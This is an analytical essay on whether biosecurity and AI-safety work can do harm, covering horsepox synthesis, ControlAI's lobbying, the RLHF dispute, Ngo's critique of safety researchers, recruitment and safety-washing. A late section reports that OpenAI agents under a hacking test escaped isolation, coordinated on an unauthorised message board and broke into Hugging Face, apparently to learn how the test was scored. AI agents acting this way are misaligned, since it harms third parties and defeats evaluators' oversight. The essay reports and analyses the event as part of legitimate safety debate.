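Smallpox was often deadly until a vaccination campaign wiped it out by 1980. The virus is now supposed to exist only in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia (Michigan Public, 2018). In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a related virus, in the laboratory. The drug company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer and more effective smallpox vaccine (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). The press reported the work in 2017. Two journals rejected the paper before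 *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

Critics worried that synthesizing horsepox would help someone recreate smallpox. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that should be left alone. If each of 100 scientists had a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 63%.

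Experts disagreed about how much the publication had revealed. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) acknowledges that specialists already knew such work was possible, because others had assembled far larger genomes. But it argues that most people would not have connected this to dangerous viruses until news coverage did so. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, were less worried, because the work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some people. Both views could be right, since the publication would be most useful to someone who was skilled enough to follow it but would not otherwise have tried.

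The case partly fits the model. One journal's acceptance was enough to publish the paper despite two rejections, although journals also reject papers for reasons unrelated to safety. The fit is weaker because Tonix had a commercial interest in the vaccine, so the disagreement may not have been purely about the common good. The curse implies that one team's willingness to go ahead was weak evidence that the work was a good idea, but not that publication was a mistake.

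Koblentz (2020) reports in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that a number of biosecurity experts and the *Washington Post*'s editorial board voiced concern. Under 80,000 Hours' rule, serious objections from that many informed people would be a reason not to publish, even though other experts disagreed. But the best time to ask for objections was before the experiment, because once the press had reported that it had worked, withholding the paper could protect only the details. Koblentz found that almost nobody reacted when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox.

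### ControlAI

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In late 2024 it began briefing British lawmakers on the risk that such systems could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, writes in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (LessWrong, February 2026) that many other policy experts said politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation. Some warned of "downside risks" and recommended campaigning on current issues instead.

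ControlAI went ahead, and Alfour reports that it briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of 112 in little more than a year. The statement they supported says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

These figures are good evidence that the experts were wrong to think politicians would not listen, at least in Britain. But that was mostly a prediction that the campaign would be useless, and 80,000 Hours would not treat such a prediction as much of a reason to stop. A warning of downside risks is more serious, and the number of supporters is little evidence of whether it was right. A campaign could win over 112 lawmakers and still make AI safety a partisan issue, tie it to a policy that later proves unpopular, or make it harder for other groups to be heard. Alfour doesn't say which harms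 the experts had in mind, so it is hard to know whether any of them happened.

The figures are also limited evidence of benefit. A commenter counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Alfour replied that the post was not meant to assess ControlAI's impact, and pointed to two debates in the House of Lords that January.

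In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign in more detail. They counted 125 supporters by May 2026 and compared the campaign with eight others. With around three staff working on Parliament, ControlAI had gained about 94 lawmakers a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a similarly structured climate campaign. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They also accept that signatures are not the same as policy and that some lawmakers might have reached similar views anyway.

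In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Out-Law News notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that such bills very rarely become law. Even if this one did, its value would depend on whether a ban made AI safer, which is part of what ControlAI and its critics disagree about. Finding out whether the campaign has done accidental harm would require asking the lawmakers who declined to support it, and the other groups trying to reach them, whether it had made those lawmakers less willing to engage.

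## Judging whether AI-safety work does harm

ControlAI's critics fear that campaigning against AI will backfire. Technical AI-safety researchers face a different charge, that their work makes AI more capable or brings more capable systems sooner. This side effect is usually called a capabilities externality. It is harmful only if faster progress is bad, and most people in the field think it is, because it leaves less time to prepare.

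### The RLHF dispute

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of a model's answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped develop the technique. He saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. It also proved very useful for making chatbots. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

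Christiano defended the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2023. He argued that RLHF had done little for AI companies' revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it anyway. He also argued that researchers needed it before they could study more ambitious kinds of oversight, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Finally, he thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be more abrupt when they found out.

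Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that had attracted far less attention. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought this was unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano was willing to accept the estimate on that basis, since $10 billion is 2–5% of the total.

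The next step is to estimate how much sooner extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, and that there was some chance ChatGPT had made a large difference to the race between Google and Microsoft.

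These estimates cover ChatGPT's whole effect, and RLHF is responsible for only part of it. Habryka put that part at half or more, which implies that RLHF sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF. If RLHF's share were 10%, Christiano's figures would imply a speedup of less than three days. So the result depends about as much on how important RLHF was to ChatGPT as on how much ChatGPT sped up AI.

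The evidence on RLHF's importance is mixed. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger without it, but the small model may have learned the tastes of the particular raters. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, became notorious for unhinged replies. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that building a real chatbot required RLHF. But Christiano had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's models with and without it, and ChatGPT was also free and much easier to use than its predecessors. RLHF probably mattered more than Christiano allowed, though even Habryka's figures suggest an acceleration of months at most.

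Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is harder to assess. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had warned him that it would help AI companies make money. If several safety researchers would each have done the work if the others hadn't, each made little difference individually, but together they may have made a large one.

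Christiano conceded one mistake. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale.

### Safety researchers at the three leading companies

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that safety researchers helped all three leading AI companies advance capabilities while believing, or at least saying, that they were making AI safer.

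At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the effort to build GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Safety researchers also worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, because a model that could look things up might be more honest. One of them later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving had already moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and later led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. In its first paper, Anthropic proposed to "tackle alignment directly", alignment being the problem of getting AI to do what people want. Ngo says that in practice this meant building the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot.

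Ngo mainly objects to how these people reasoned. People can tell many stories about what would have happened without their work, and it is tempting to pick one that justifies a prestigious, well-paid job. He compares this to an investor who thinks the stock market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts.

Ngo's best example is the "overhang" argument. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could let AI improve suddenly once somebody exploits it. Some safety researchers argued that faster progress now would use up the overhang and make later progress slower. Ngo points out that people used this argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. One commenter replied that the argument is about how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous. On this view,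 if AI reaches that point sooner, it will have fewer chips to run on, so the most dangerous period should last longer and give people more time to respond. The reply is coherent, but it doesn't establish whether the extra time in that period is worth the time lost before it.

Ngo says he isn't confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably predict effects on that scale, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. He recommends that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many similar people, which addresses cases where several researchers would each have done the work if the others hadn't. He also recommends that they say publicly what would change their minds.

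Ngo also had to retract a claim in his essay, which originally criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back the "scaling laws" paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. Ngo had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as the paper's senior author. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. The correction doesn't affect most of the history, but it shows how easy it is to misjudge other people's motives as well as one's own.

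Several of the people he criticises, or their colleagues, responded. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and should change course if those choices had made things worse. He doubted that they had. He argued that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products more valuable. He also thought things could be much worse, since today's models mostly refrain from causing the havoc they are capable of and write out much of their reasoning in language people can read. But he agreed that the overhang arguments look bad in retrospect.

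Another researcher, who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team, thought Ngo's history was largely right but that it didn't reflect his own reasoning, since he had argued against the case for WebGPT at the time. Irving had already written that safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the benefits often justified the speedup, but he was uneasy about that argument.

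When a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, had praised an early RLHF paper, Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Yudkowsky mostly liked that the paper measured how the technique fails when pushed too far.

### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Anthropic has long said that it exists partly because safety research must be done on "frontier" systems, the most capable available. If that is true, learning how to make AI safe may require speeding up AI development somewhat.

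A 2026 analysis of 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 suggests that AI-safety research usually doesn't need frontier models. A language model judged how much each one's main result depended on advanced AI. Only 2.7% needed a frontier model. Another 33% benefited from stronger models but could have established the main result without the best ones, and the remaining 64% needed only weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model. The scores are rough. The analyst checked only ten by hand and agreed exactly with five, though none of the disagreements was about whether a frontier model was necessary. The analysis also leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies, where frontier models probably matter most.

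Most safety researchers can't justify building better models by saying that their research requires them. The argument is stronger for people who test what new models can do, or who work on controlling models that might resist, because a weak model may not show the behaviour they need to study. But they need access to a frontier model, which doesn't necessarily require helping to build one.

### Recruiting more safety researchers

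The same dispute extends to training and recruiting safety researchers. Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose team for this work gave away over $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), she argues that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles your impact. In a 2023 survey of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60% listed a programme or organisation funded by her team as one of the four biggest influences on their careers.

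The survey is decent evidence that recruitment changes careers, although the funder ran it and found some of the respondents through the organisations it was evaluating. It does not show that the new careers do good, and if they do harm, recruitment multiplies that harm just as effectively. Bergal acknowledges that these programmes can misrepresent ideas, alienate potential supporters or empower people who make things worse, but thinks the benefits have been substantially larger.

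One critic argued that such recruitment led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it has probably been strongly net negative if those companies are counted among its effects. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly should count the benefits as broadly, including a community that was thinking about AI risk years before most governments. He thought the total was plausibly, but not obviously, negative. Others doubted that much useful time had been lost by speeding up AI, and expected future recruitment to speed it up far less now that so much outside money has arrived.

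Suppose the world does 100 times as much capabilities research as safety research, and every hour of safety work also produces as much capabilities progress as an hour of capabilities research. Doubling safety research would then double progress on safety but speed up capabilities by only about 1%. One commenter on Ngo's essay defended safety research on roughly these grounds. Another replied that nobody knows how to measure a unit of either kind of progress, and that people with mixed motives will overrate the safety benefit. RLHF is a good reason to take the reply seriously, because it shows that a single technique can matter far more than the hours spent on it would suggest.

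As a rule of thumb, Habryka expects a programme to do harm if it mostly sends people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI, and good if it puts people in a position to help others understand what is happening. This seems more useful than judging recruitment as a whole.

### A test using benchmarks

Many safety benchmarks may partly measure how capable a model is. Researchers tested this in 2024 by giving dozens of models safety benchmarks and tests of general knowledge and reasoning, then checking whether the same models did well on both. One of the researchers noted in a comment on Ngo's essay that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capabilities. The correlated benchmarks included ones that measure how well a model matches human preferences, which is what RLHF trains it to do.

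A high correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capabilities is a warning sign of safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary capability gains or weak safety work as real progress on safety. If larger models score better only because they know more, a company can improve its score without doing any safety research. The researchers recommend that anyone publishing a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capabilities. One reader asked whether the researchers had figures for models from 2025 and 2026, which would show whether the pattern has lasted.

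However, the correlation doesn't show that safety research accelerated AI. Both scores can rise because companies used more computing power, even if nobody worked on safety. A low correlation doesn't show that a project is harmless either. RLHF could make a model much more pleasant to use, and so attract billions of dollars, without improving its score on a physics exam. To measure a technique's direct effect on capabilities, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it. Estimating its effect on investment would still require guesswork like Christiano's and Habryka's.

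### Other ways safety work could backfire

Schmied lists several other ways AI-safety work could do harm. Activists could turn people against the cause, and political polarisation over AI could be very damaging. Regulation could increase the risk of war between great powers, or concentrate power in ways that help authoritarian governments. Spreading power more widely could make misuse easier. Since both concentrating and spreading power carry risks, the list is useful for checking a particular proposal, but not for deciding whether to support regulation in general. Ngo, for example, worries that politicians could pass a bill to "pause AI" that in practice lets one party or a favoured company continue.

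Schmied also suggests that a takeover by people using AI might be worse than a takeover by AI itself, in which case preventing only an AI takeover could be a mistake. Attempts to control AI might make it hostile towards the people controlling it. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, control could also harm them directly. These possibilities are very speculative, but they are a reason for researchers who design controls to consider what it would be like to be subject to them.

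Safety-washing is a more immediate concern. One commenter on Schmied's list accused Anthropic of recruiting naive young effective altruists to do safety work that amounts to little more than public relations. Marks, who works at Anthropic, says that in his experience its leaders generally respond well to good arguments from safety staff, but he can't easily prove this to outsiders. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, wrote under Ngo's essay that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science fiction, and to say that its AI would be safe because a team of experts was building it. The safety team's existence became a reason not to discuss the danger. The practice changed after months of internal lobbying.

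Schmied rejects the idea that models could learn to behave badly from stories about AI causing disasters, many of which were written by safety researchers. He argues that models learn from a huge amount of other text, and that later training pushes them away from simply imitating it. That is a reasonable guess about the size of the effect, but experiments could settle it much better than argument. Researchers could add such stories to a model's training data or remove them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes after the usual later training.

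### The Hugging Face break-in

Most of these harms depend on long chains of cause and effect, but in July 2026 a safety test did harm much more directly. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

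This test was itself dangerous, although its purpose was to reveal danger before anyone got hurt. That is not a reason for companies to stop testing, since agents capable of this would also be dangerous if nobody had tested them. But an evaluator should include the chance of escape when estimating a test's expected harm, rather than assume that the harm is fixed and small. That chance is likely to rise as the models improve. The break-in did give politicians and researchers a concrete example of misbehaving AI, which may turn out to be valuable, though nobody would have approved the test for that reason.

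### Withholding results

Researchers who fear that their work will also advance AI capabilities can choose not to publish it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI-safety groups, adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default for this reason. Ngo praises both MIRI's policy and an independent researcher known as Janus. Models do better when asked to reason step by step, and Janus knew this for more than a year before the technique became common practice, but seems not to have publicised it widely for fear of speeding up AI.

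Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Marks thinks it holds back science, because other researchers can't check or build on hidden results. Secrecy also only delays an idea until someone else has it, and a single person who disagrees with the secrecy can publish the idea, an example of the unilateralist's curse. A researcher who urged the AI group EleutherAI not to publicise step-by-step reasoning now doubts that his request made any difference and isn't sure he would make it again.

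Restraint is also bad for a career. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that at a retreat in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group decided not to write about these ideas and worked on theory instead. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. He thinks few people can keep making this sacrifice, and that most will gradually come to believe the better-paid work is harmless or even helpful. Ngo describes much the same self-deception.

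Ngo hopes that small communities will learn to reward restraint, but this is hard because anyone can claim to have shown it. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a dangerous idea, which would let them prove later that they had it first without revealing it now. Another commenter had considered doing this but gave up because they had decided not to use the idea, and showing that it was any good would have taken a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.
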